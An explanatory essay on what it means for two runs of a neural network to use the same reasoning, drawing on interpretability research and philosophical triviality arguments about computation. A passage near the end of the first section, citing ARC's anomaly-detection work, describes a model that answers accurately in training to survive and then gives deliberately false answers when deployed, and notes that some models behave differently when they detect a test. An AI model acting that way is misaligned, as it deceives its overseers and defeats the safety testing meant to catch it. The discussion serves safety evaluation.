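# When two runs of a neural network count as the same reasoning

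## What does it mean to ask whether two runs use the same reasoning?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and predict the text that follows. Developers test a network before they release it, and people then use it on inputs that nobody tested. Whether the test results still hold depends partly on whether the network reaches its answers the same way in both settings. It is hard to state precisely what it means for two runs of one network to reach their answers the same way.

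"Reasoning" here means the internal process that leads from input to output. It need not resemble human thought. It is also distinct from the explanation a chatbot may write beside its answer, since that explanation is itself output.

### Weights, activations and runs

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces negative totals with zero. For example, if a unit has the weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 = −1, which the rule replaces with 0. The unit's value changed, but its weights stayed the same. A value that the network computes internally, or a list of such values, is called an activation.

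Training sets a network's weights, and developers usually freeze them afterwards. A run is one execution of the network on one input, with all the internal values, or activations, that it produces. Two runs of a frozen network therefore share every weight but may share hardly any activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to the binary instructions of a compiled program, the activations to the contents of its memory, and the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) to the processor.

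Researchers can also intervene on a run by forcing an internal variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If the final answer changes, the later steps were relying on that variable. In work on language models, the forced value often comes from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes running the network on a prompt, running it again on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, and then repeating one run with a single component's activation taken from the other.

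### Two ways to square a number

Multiplying 4 by 4 gives 16, and so does adding the first four odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7. The second method squares any whole number, because the k-th odd number, 2k − 1, equals k² − (k − 1)². Each addition therefore moves the running total from one square to the next: 1, 4, 9, 16.

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The squaring function, for example, pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 4, and 3 with 9. A procedure, or algorithm, is a way of getting from the input to the output. Multiplying n by itself and adding the first n odd numbers are different procedures for squaring n. They pass through different intermediate values, take different numbers of steps, and go wrong in different ways.

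We can put both methods into a single program that takes a number n and a flag. If the flag is 0, the program multiplies n by itself. If the flag is 1, it starts a running total at zero and adds the first n odd numbers. When n is 4, the program prints 16 with either flag. The two runs use the same code but compute the answer differently, and an intervention shows this. In the adding run, the total is 4 after two additions. If we change it to 10 at that point, the program adds 5 and 7 and prints 22. If we write 10 into the same memory cell during the multiplying run, the program still prints 16, because that run never reads the cell.

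Two runs with the same weights may still use different reasoning, just as two runs of the same program may take different branches. A network contains no line that begins "if the flag is 1", but its weights can have the same effect. For example, a unit can have a weight of −100 on the input that carries the flag. As long as its other inputs add up to less than 100, a flag of 1 silences the unit and a flag of 0 has no effect on it. A whole group of units can be switched off in this way on some inputs and take part in the computation on others, without any change to the weights.

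Researchers have built networks of this kind on purpose. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes language models trained to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow one fixed, unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on a task with two cues. One cue meant the network had to copy a word-piece from earlier in the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. By disabling components directly, the researchers found six trained models in which the two rules depended on different groups of components. In both experiments the two methods often give different answers, so the outputs offer a clue to which one the network used, which makes these cases easier than the squaring program, whose outputs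 offer no clue.

The two runs of the squaring program do share a procedure if we describe them only as reading the flag and then taking the matching branch. People who disagree about whether the runs share a procedure agree on every fact about the program, but differ over how much detail a description should keep. A claim that two runs share their reasoning therefore means little unless it specifies the level of description.

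The same goes for saying that a network follows "the same policy" in testing and in use. In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions. If "the same policy" means only that a single function maps all inputs to outputs, then the squaring program also has one policy, a function of n and the flag together. Every deterministic program has one policy in this sense, so this doesn't show whether the network uses the same procedure in testing and in use.

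### What behaviour leaves open

A third way to square numbers is to look up the answers in a table. The philosopher Ned Block built a famous argument on this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a team of programmers listing every one in which one party's contributions all make sense. A simple machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

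The obvious objection is that the list would be too large to build. Block assumes that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to do so. The reply seems right, but we can learn little from the example about the networks people can actually build, which are far too small to store such a list.

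Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the conclusion on other grounds. He argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the question about runs, because both sides accept that the machine looks its answers up and that a person does not. Block also concedes that a difference in procedure need not matter to intelligence. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information differently.

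Two networks can behave identically while using different procedures, and a recent result shows this mathematically for recurrent and feed-forward networks. A recurrent network's units feed back into one another and are reused at every time step, whereas signals in a feed-forward network travel one way only. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with the same input-output behaviour after any number of time steps, T, fixed in advance. The proof covers networks whose units are either on or off and all update at once, each independently of the others given the previous state. The twin consists of T + 1 copies of the recurrent network's n units, stacked in layers. The bottom layer holds the starting state, and each unit in the layers above applies its original's rule to the layer directly below.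 The top layer then has exactly the same probability of landing in each possible state as the recurrent network has after T steps. The twin needs only n(T + 1) units, so matching a four-unit network over ten steps takes 44.

He and colleagues also work through a pair of small networks by hand. One has four noisy units, each of which reads the other three. The other is a chain in which each unit copies its predecessor. Two steps after the input arrives, the output matches it with a probability of about 0.578 in both networks, from every starting state. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but also recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The networks also behave differently after one step or three, so whether behaviour can distinguish them depends on the delay the experimenter chooses.

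Such differences can arise without anyone engineering them. The same researchers trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached perfect accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Three questions that run together

Discussions of "the same computation" tend to slide between three questions.

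One question is whether a system implements a particular algorithm. Answering it means comparing something concrete, such as a network or a calculator, with an abstract procedure, such as adding odd numbers. Under a loose enough standard, nearly every system counts as implementing nearly every algorithm, which is the problem philosophers raise in triviality arguments.

Another question is whether two algorithms are the same. Adding 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 uses the same numbers as adding 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, but the running totals are 7, 12, 15 and 16 instead of the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16. The feed-forward twin raises the same question. Its layers go through the states that the recurrent network goes through in time, so one could say that it carries out the same steps with the loop written out in full. He and colleagues treat the two as different mechanisms because they differ in integrated information, a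 measure of how far a system's workings resist division into separate parts. Which view is right depends on which properties the two must share to count as the same. The problem also arises in trained language models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models trained to follow a series of rearrangements learn one of two methods. Some combine the rearrangements in groups across successive layers. Others first work out a simple odd-or-even property of the overall rearrangement and then compute what remains.

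The question in this report is whether two runs of one system use the same mechanism, meaning the same internal causal process. The answer can be "no" even when the system clearly implements a given algorithm. The squaring program carries out its branching algorithm perfectly, yet two of its runs use different mechanisms. An experimenter can also find a difference between runs without being able to name either procedure. For example, the intervention on the running total would reveal the difference to someone who had never read the code. Showing that two runs use the same mechanism is harder, because the natural way to do it is to show that both carry out the same algorithm, which raises every difficulty about implementation.

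A single run may contain several mechanisms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "motley mix" of them working in parallel. In its example, the sum 36 + 59, separate mechanisms reinforce one another at the answer, 95. Two runs could therefore share some mechanisms but not others, and a plain yes or no about whether they use the same reasoning would misdescribe them.

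The other complication is that the word "mechanism" is ambiguous. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, gives an example from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and checking whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Primes always pass, but so do certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, because of coincidences among their factors. For example, 563 passes because it is prime, while 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes because of such coincidences. ARC counts these as two mechanisms, although the program does the same kind of arithmetic on both numbers and no variable inside it records which case it is in. If a mechanism is the causal process inside the run, there is only one here, and the difference lies in the mathematical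 explanation of why each number passes. ARC acknowledges that it lacks a formal definition, and guesses at a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough for its purposes.

Safety testers need to know whether two runs use the same reasoning because they test some inputs and draw conclusions about others. Suppose that the adding branch of the squaring program stops after 1,000 additions. Every test succeeds if the tester tries numbers of any size with the flag at 0 but only numbers up to 1,000 with the flag at 1. Then someone enters 2,000 with the flag at 1, and the program prints 1,000,000 instead of 4,000,000. The tester had tested the same code but didn't know that the large numbers had all gone through the other branch. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the general problem as telling whether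 a good-looking output on a new input was produced "for the normal reason", the one behind the good outputs seen in training. Its most worrying case is a model that predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, then gives deliberately false answers once deployed. Some models do behave differently when they detect a test, so the flag in such a case could be any sign that the test is over.

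## Can any physical process be said to run any program?

Before we can say that one run adds odd numbers and another multiplies, we need to know when a physical system counts as carrying out a procedure. On what philosophers call the simple mapping view, it does so if the series of states it goes through can be paired with the procedure's states so that the steps match. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that a rock passes this test for a vast range of programs.

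### The simple mapping view

The argument uses finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. The simplest kind takes no input. For example, one such machine has two states, A and B, and goes from A to B and back again forever.

On the simple mapping view, a physical system implements such an automaton over some period if we can assign each of its physical states to a state of the automaton so that, whenever the system moves from physical state p to physical state q, the automaton's rule leads from the state assigned to p to the state assigned to q. For example, a flashing lamp implements the automaton that alternates between A and B, with "on" assigned to A and "off" to B.

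Much of the view's appeal is that it allows a computer to be made of anything. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) collects examples from writers who welcome this: computers built from cogs and levers, from water pipes, and from cats that strain at a leash to pull open a gate. The view also lets many physical states count as one computational state. Any sensible account has to allow this, because the voltage in a memory cell is never exactly the same twice, and engineers treat a whole range of voltages as a 1. Putnam's argument relies on the same freedom, but puts no limit on which physical states can be grouped together.

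### Putnam's rock

Putnam had been the leading defender of the idea that mental states are computational states, but he publicly gave it up in *Representation and Reality* (1988), as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recounts. In an appendix to his book, he offers a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. According to *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), the theorem covers automata without inputs or outputs, for any number of steps and over any stretch of time.

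Putnam's proof needs two assumptions about physics, which Chrisley quotes in full in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1995). The first is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except perhaps at certain points. The second is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argues for the second on the grounds that signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object, so some detail of its state always differs from one moment to the next.

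Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and suppose we want it to go through the sequence ABABABA. Let s₁ be the set of total physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Then we define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock is in a for the first minute, in b for the second, in a for the third, and so on. If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock has gone through ABABABA.

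States such as a and b are called disjunctive because an "or" joins their parts. They don't overlap, on the assumption that the rock never repeats a physical state. Chrisley points out that if s₂ and s₃ shared even one physical state, the rock would be in both A and B whenever it was in that state.

The recipe also works for other automata, since we only need to write down the sequence we want and group the minutes to fit. For example, we can label the first four minutes with the running totals from either of the two ways of adding odd numbers to square 4.

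| Minute starting | Rock is in | Alternating automaton | Adding 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 | Adding 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | 1 | 7 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | 4 | 12 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | 9 | 15 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | 16 | 16 |

By this standard, the rock squares 4 by adding upwards and also by adding downwards during the same four minutes, so it would be pointless to ask which method it used.

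Disputing the physics would not remove the problem. Chrisley notes that the continuity assumption belongs to classical rather than quantum physics, and he doubts that Putnam has shown that systems never repeat a state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts this second assumption and observes that the result would be striking even if it held only for systems that happen never to repeat a state.

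Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" as a real state of the rock, so he doesn't object to Putnam's argument on that ground. He also rejects the objection that Putnam's states change with time. The state a is a fixed collection of physical conditions, and the clock times only help us identify those conditions.

### Searle's wall

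John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in an address to the American Philosophical Association. He claimed that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program" (WordStar was a word processor), because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement every program, including any that the brain runs.

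Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), credits one to Jack Copeland. Copeland considered computers that store numbers in slots called registers. He showed in 1996 that any object with enough distinguishable parts has a labelling under which it runs a given algorithm, as long as a register can be in different parts of the object at different times. Putnam labels the total state of the rock, whereas Copeland labels parts of the wall and lets the labels move.

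*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a waterfall instead of a wall. The laws of physics take each starting state of the waterfall to some final state. We could label the starting states with chess positions and each final state with a good move, and say that the waterfall plays chess. But someone would have to work out the moves before writing the labels. The paper therefore requires an efficient way of encoding a chess position in the waterfall and reading off a move. This explains why nobody can win a game by consulting a waterfall, and the same is true of the rock, since we supplied all the running totals in the table. But the efficiency requirement doesn't rescue the simple mapping view, which requires only that a suitable mapping exists, however hard it is to find.

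### Systems with inputs and outputs

Putnam's claim about rocks covers only automata without inputs and outputs. He accepted that we can't label inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. For automata that have them, he claimed only that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that relation.

This version matters more for neural networks, which take inputs and give outputs. Chalmers illustrates it with two automata. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, any system that implements the first also implements the second. Likewise, any system that squares numbers correctly would be multiplying, adding odd numbers and looking up the answer in a table, all at the same time.

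Putnam applied this result to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states are organised. Functionalism was supposed to improve on behaviourism, which looks only at behaviour. But if any system with the right behaviour has every internal organisation that could produce that behaviour, Putnam argued, then "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism". Block's conversation machine would have the same internal organisation as a person who gave the same replies, and Block would lose his reason for calling it unintelligent.

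### What would have happened otherwise

The rock matched the automaton on one occasion, but Chalmers objects that implementation requires more. If the system were in a given state, however it got there, it would have to move to the right next state. This requirement is counterfactual, meaning that it covers circumstances that may never arise, and the rock does not meet it.

Even for the steps the rock took, its match with the automaton depends on the actual conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a physical state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam's mapping also leaves out steps that the automaton could take but didn't. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so the mapping pairs them with nothing, although their rules are part of the automaton. The rock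 matches only a trace, the sequence of states on one particular run.

The squaring program does better than the rock because, when we changed its running total to 10, it carried on adding from there. No state of the rock in the table stands for a total of 10. We could pick one to stand for it, but we would have no reason to expect the rock to go on to the states for 15 and then 22.

Putnam expected critics to ask for a causal link between a and b. He argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could use the rock's earlier state and the conditions at its boundary from then on to deduce that the rock would move into b. Chalmers replies that the later boundary conditions aren't allowed, because they already include the surroundings' future effects on the rock. Chrisley thinks Putnam's idea of causation is too weak, and uses one of Putnam's own examples to show why. Smith's face twitches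 at the moment he drops a stone on a glass. If the only possible histories are the one with both events and the one with neither, we can deduce from the twitch that the glass will break, even though the twitch doesn't cause it to break.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. His concern is consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) argues that if a machine were conscious simply because it went through certain states, a digital counter or a rock could be conscious in the same way.

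Even the weaker claim is a problem for deciding whether two runs count as the same reasoning. If we look only at a run's trace, which is the list of its activations, and may group the entries as we like, we can read many different procedures into it. To find out which one the network followed, we also need to know what it would have done if some of those activations had been different.

It is less clear which of these possibilities matter to a single run. If we delete the multiplying branch from the squaring program, the program as a whole changes, but a run with the flag at 1 still adds odd numbers as before. Chalmers mentions a similar puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking an idle connection could change a system's conscious experience. Requiring every rule of the automaton to hold makes sense for deciding what a program implements, but it seems too strict for explaining how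 one run reached its answer.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own demand is easy to meet for automata without inputs. The system needs only a clock and a dial. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of states, whatever happens around it. The dial, which could be marks on a rock, can take many positions and stays wherever someone puts it.

The automaton alternates between states A and B or between C and D, depending on where it starts. We can assign its states to combinations of clock and dial states.

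| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

On the actual run the dial is at 1, and the system goes through A, B, A, B. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock reached 3, the system would have been in C and would have moved to D at the next tick, as the rule requires. The same holds for every other square in the table. Passing clouds make no difference because the clock is reliable, and states that the actual run never reaches have their own row.

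For a larger automaton, we start a new row with any state that hasn't yet appeared and fill in the rest of the row by following the rules. The states in the last column also need successors, so Chalmers assumes that the clock never runs out of new states, which he considers fairly realistic.

So a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, including the transitions that would have occurred from other states, even though the clock and dial don't affect each other. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe anything interesting. Each state has only one successor, so the automaton, like a wind-up toy, can only follow sequences that never branch and eventually loop.

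Programs that take inputs are harder to handle, because the clock ticks the same way whatever the system receives. Chalmers finds that a memory of all past inputs can replace the clock. For example, a device might read ones and zeros, report correctly whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, and keep a record of everything it has read. When the record is 101, we can call the state "even". If a 1 then arrives, the record becomes 1011 and the state becomes "odd". We could also say that the device counts the ones, and call these same states "two" and "three". Every counterfactual holds under both labellings, because different histories never produce the same record.

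With a dial added, the device implements every finite-state automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The system that always outputs zero becomes a prime-tester once it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers admits this is counterintuitive. By the same reasoning, he says, two people who behave alike would implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces such results to our freedom to define states however we like, including by joining conditions with "or". Chalmers's remedy is to use automata whose states have several separate parts.

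### What the arguments prove

Shagrir sets out the triviality argument in two premises: every physical object has a structure-preserving mapping to every automaton, and such a mapping is enough for implementation. Together they imply that every object implements every automaton. The first premise is somewhat too broad, as we saw, but mappings are so easy to find that the second can't be right. Even a mapping that supports counterfactuals isn't enough for implementation if we can group states without limit.

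Searle wanted a stronger conclusion, that nothing is a computer except relative to someone who treats it as one. He compared computers with chairs. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it functions as one only for someone who uses it that way. The wall example doesn't establish his stronger conclusion. Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but said the deeper problem would remain.

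Chrisley seems right to reply that whether an object can be interpreted in a certain way, under fixed constraints, also depends on the object, even though whether someone does interpret it that way depends on the observer.

 

Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electrical gate that outputs 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If we count anything above 5 volts as a 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND-gate. If we count anything above 2.5 volts as a 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR-gate. We choose the cut-off, but the gate's wiring determines which function it computes under that choice. No single cut-off makes it an XOR-gate, which outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

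Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, defends a general version of this point. Even if every object implements every computation under some description, a claim about which computation it implements under a particular description can still be informative, and it can be false.

Searle's worry about observers is also weaker for a neural network than for a brain. He grants that the user of a shop-bought computer supplies the interpretation. Everyone agrees which numbers the voltages in such a machine stand for, and so which activations a network produces. It remains open whether those activations match the steps of some simpler algorithm, and here we are again free to choose how to group states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under minimal conditions and with no limits on the mapping, every neural network implements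 every algorithm.

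## Which further conditions would rule out trivial matches?

The rock and the clock with a dial pass the simple mapping test because it lets us group their physical states however we like. Philosophers have proposed several limits on that freedom. Most of these philosophers wanted to know what makes a laptop a computer, or a brain a mind, so their conditions apply to whole systems. Some conditions that separate laptops from rocks help little in deciding whether two runs on the same laptop use the same procedure.

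### Separate parts

In Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, one for each of several components. Rules determine each component's next value from the current values of the components and any input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component. We label the states of each region separately, and every rule must hold for every combination of labels, including combinations that never occur.

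For example, an automaton that adds odd numbers has one component for the running total and another for the next odd number. From a total of 4 and a next odd number of 5, it goes to 9 and 7. If the total had been 10 instead, the automaton would have gone to 15 and 7. With ten possible values for each component, there are a hundred combinations, and the same two sets of labels must work for all of them. We could label one half of Putnam's rock with totals and the other half with odd numbers, but we would have no reason to expect the halves to behave correctly in new combinations.

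The condition also rules out the device that passed the earlier test by recording all its inputs. Suppose the device has three parts, each of which keeps its own record of every input. Each part's next state then depends only on its own record and the new input. In the adding procedure, the next total also depends on the odd number held in the other component, so no labelling of the device's parts will make it match the procedure.

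Chalmers found one design that still allows trivial matches. At every step, each part copies the contents of all the parts into its own record. Different histories always leave a part in different states, so we can label the states to suit any automaton. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. Chalmers thinks that probably no physically possible system works this way. He still counts the design as a false implementation, and suggests that a better definition might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, though he leaves the details open.

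Chalmers also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value to wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to keep track of it, so the value has no region of its own. But we can't simply drop the requirement, because we could then define "the total is 4" as any state of the whole system that we had labelled with a total of 4, and the components would be separate only in our description. Chalmers suggests treating the computer as implementing a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers and is related to the simpler one purely mathematically. This works for virtual memory because engineers know how the pointers work. It is harder to apply to a neural network, which may spread one quantity over many units and use the same units for other quantities, with no pointer that anyone can look up.

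Chalmers's condition alone is little help in deciding whether two runs count as the same reasoning, because a frozen network is itself an automaton with many components, its units, and every run follows the same rules. At that level all runs match trivially, just as every deterministic program trivially has one policy. To learn more, we need a simpler automaton and some way to check whether it describes both runs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes this approach by recasting Chalmers's automata as causal models, with a variable for each component.

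### Natural states

In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that a bucket of water could work as a vending machine, an example Schiller goes through in *The Swapping Constraint*. The machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a Coke for 15 cents, so it needs three internal states, for no money, 5 cents and 10 cents. If the coins are dropped into the bucket instead, each one puts the water into a state it has never been in before and sends out ripples that will never recur exactly. A device at the surface ignores some ripples, releases a Coke in response to others, and releases a Coke with 5 cents change in response to the rest. A designer who knew how the water would respond to every sequence of coins could build the device so that customers always got what they paid for.

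We can then group the water's states to match the machine's. We label a state "5 cents" whenever the device will go on to respond as a machine holding 5 cents should. This match also holds for sequences of coins that nobody inserts, so requiring it to hold for counterfactual inputs doesn't rule it out.

To rule out trivial matches, Godfrey-Smith requires the physical states we group together to resemble one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. A real vending machine's "5 cents" states meet this requirement because they differ only in details such as temperature, while the bucket's "5 cents" states may have nothing in common except the label.

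But requiring the states to be alike leaves open how alike they must be, and in what respect. Two very different voltages can both count as a 1, and two almost equal voltages can count as different digits if the cut-off falls between them.

Schiller replaces resemblance with a test. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing the pattern of the system's later responses. A vending machine would go on selling Cokes correctly if we swapped two of its "5 cents" states. Swapping two of the bucket's "5 cents" states would change the ripples made by the next coins, and we would have to rebuild the device at the surface, which Schiller doesn't allow. He doesn't prove that every trivial system fails, but the bucket could pass only by an extraordinary coincidence.

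Schiller limits the test to states of one system or of similarly built systems, because a part from a silicon computer won't work in a computer made of tin cans and string. He also worries that a part worn with age may not fit with newer ones. Neither problem affects two runs of a frozen network, because both use the same weights.

The test works well for comparing runs, but swapping equal values gives weak evidence that they use the same reasoning. Suppose the squaring program adds odd numbers for both n = 4 and n = 6. After two additions, both runs have a total of 4, so swapping the totals changes neither answer. But copying that 4 into the same memory cell during a multiplying run wouldn't change the answer either, because that run never reads the cell. To tell an adding run from a multiplying run, we have to insert a value that should change the answer, such as the 10 that made the adding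 run print 22.

### Representation

Shagrir and Mark Sprevak both defend versions of the semantic view, which holds that a physical state can be a computational state only if it represents something. Jerry Fodor summarized the view as "no computation without representation". This condition excludes the rock, because its state at 12:02 represents 9 only to someone reading our table.

The best argument for the view comes from systems that fit two computations equally well. Shagrir's electrical gate has the same causes and effects whether we call it an AND-gate or an OR-gate. But suppose the gate is part of an alarm, where an input above 5 volts means a door is open and an output above 5 volts means both doors are open. Then what the voltages represent gives us a reason to call it an AND-gate.

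Piccinini rejects the view that computation requires representation, and treats what a mechanism computes as a separate question from what, if anything, it represents. A computer can sort strings of meaningless letters, and the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to require that symbols stand for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the semantic condition excludes trivial cases only if representation is rare. If every physical state carries information, and carrying information is enough to represent something, then the rock still computes. A defender can add a further requirement, for example that other parts of the system use the representation, which seems sensible but is largely a requirement about causes.

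In *Computational Implementation* (2016), Michael Rescorla treats implementation as a basic concept and does not define it in other terms. He points out that cause, person and knowledge have also resisted definition. He may be right, but this gives too little guidance to someone who is unsure whether two runs carry out the same procedure.

The semantic view can also count physically identical runs as different computations. Two identical systems could have different surroundings, one containing water and the other a different substance that looks just like it. The same internal symbol would then stand for water in the first system and for the other substance in the second. Some defenders of the semantic view, called externalists, conclude that the two systems are in different computational states. By that standard, two runs with exactly the same activations could be different computations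 if the network's surroundings had changed in between. This seems wrong if the aim is to predict the network's behaviour, since nothing inside it differs. Internalists say the two systems compute the same thing. Frances Egan, for example, classifies computational states by their mathematical contents, such as numbers, which physically identical systems share.

### Function and information

In Piccinini's own account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions and work together to process something, such as a string of digits, according to a rule. A heart's function is to pump blood, and the function of a calculator's adder is to add. The parts of a rock have no functions, so the rock doesn't compute.

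Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. If a computer malfunctions and gives the wrong output, then on this account it has failed to compute the function it was supposed to compute, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed a different function.

The difference matters when one run goes wrong. In the squaring program above, the adding branch stops after 1,000 additions. When someone enters 2,000, we could say that the run follows the usual procedure and breaks down, or that it correctly follows a different procedure, "add at most 1,000 odd numbers". A programmer's specification would settle which description is right, but a trained network's units have no such specification. Training might give units their functions, much as natural selection gave hearts theirs, but if the training examples never went above 1,000, both descriptions would fit those examples equally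 well.

Piccinini and Neal Anderson have since developed a condition that doesn't mention functions. Their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) calls it the robust mapping account. Its most important requirement is that each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state we assign to it.

Suppose a rock warms in the sun from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If we label T and T + 2 as 0 and the other two as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. But someone who knows that the temperature is T + 2 also knows that this is the second 0, which they couldn't learn from the label alone. The mapping fails because the temperature carries this extra information.

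According to Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, the book uses this requirement against a construction inspired by Chalmers's. For example, we labelled the input-recording device's record 101 "even" because it contains two ones, but the record also shows that three inputs arrived and in what order. Anderson and Piccinini call a mapping that fails only the information requirement "weak" and one that passes "robust". A "strong" mapping must also describe a system that someone can use to compute.

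In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need a general criterion. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the same pile of card is fifty-two cards or one deck, depending on the concept we count with. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial or that we need a rule for which counts are legitimate, because we choose the concept that suits our question. Anderson and Piccinini reply on the same page that both counts reflect real divisions of the pile into parts, whereas arbitrary labels for a rock's states capture nothing about its structure. They agree that one system can have several robust descriptions. So even if their criterion succeeds, we still have to say which description we are using when we compare two runs.

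The information requirement also seems too strict for networks, at least if every exact activation counts as a separate physical state. Suppose a network marks "even" with the value 0.9 after some inputs and 1.1 after others, and the later layers respond to both in the same way. The exact value carries information about the earlier inputs that the label "even" doesn't, so the mapping isn't robust. But the two values pass Schiller's test, because swapping them doesn't change what follows. Schiller's test gives the better answer here, since a trace of the input that no later step uses is a poor reason to say that two runs differ in their reasoning.

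### How much work the mapping does

In all the trivial examples, whoever writes the labels has already done the computing. Jack Copeland objected that people construct such mappings after the fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes his view, we should first identify a system's physical states and settle what each one stands for, then keep those labels fixed while the computational description generates the later states. This procedure fails for Putnam's rock after the first minute, because the label for the second minute has to come from somewhere other than the rock.

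Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the source of the chess-playing waterfall example, limits how much computation the mapping itself can do. If the mapping could play chess unaided, we wouldn't need the waterfall. Millhouse (2019) considers program length instead of computational effort, and favours the mapping that needs the shortest program to turn a physical description into a computational one.

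Both measures have trouble with small cases. A mapping that labels a waterfall so that it squares the numbers from 1 to 4 needs only four entries, so it is quick to use and short to write. The length of a program also depends on the language we write it in, and there is no obvious length at which a mapping becomes too long. The best response is to compare mappings instead of looking for a cut-off, and to test them on inputs that weren't used to write them. A one-page mapping that works for a million new inputs can't contain a list of all the answers, but it might still calculate them, so we also need Aaronson's limit.

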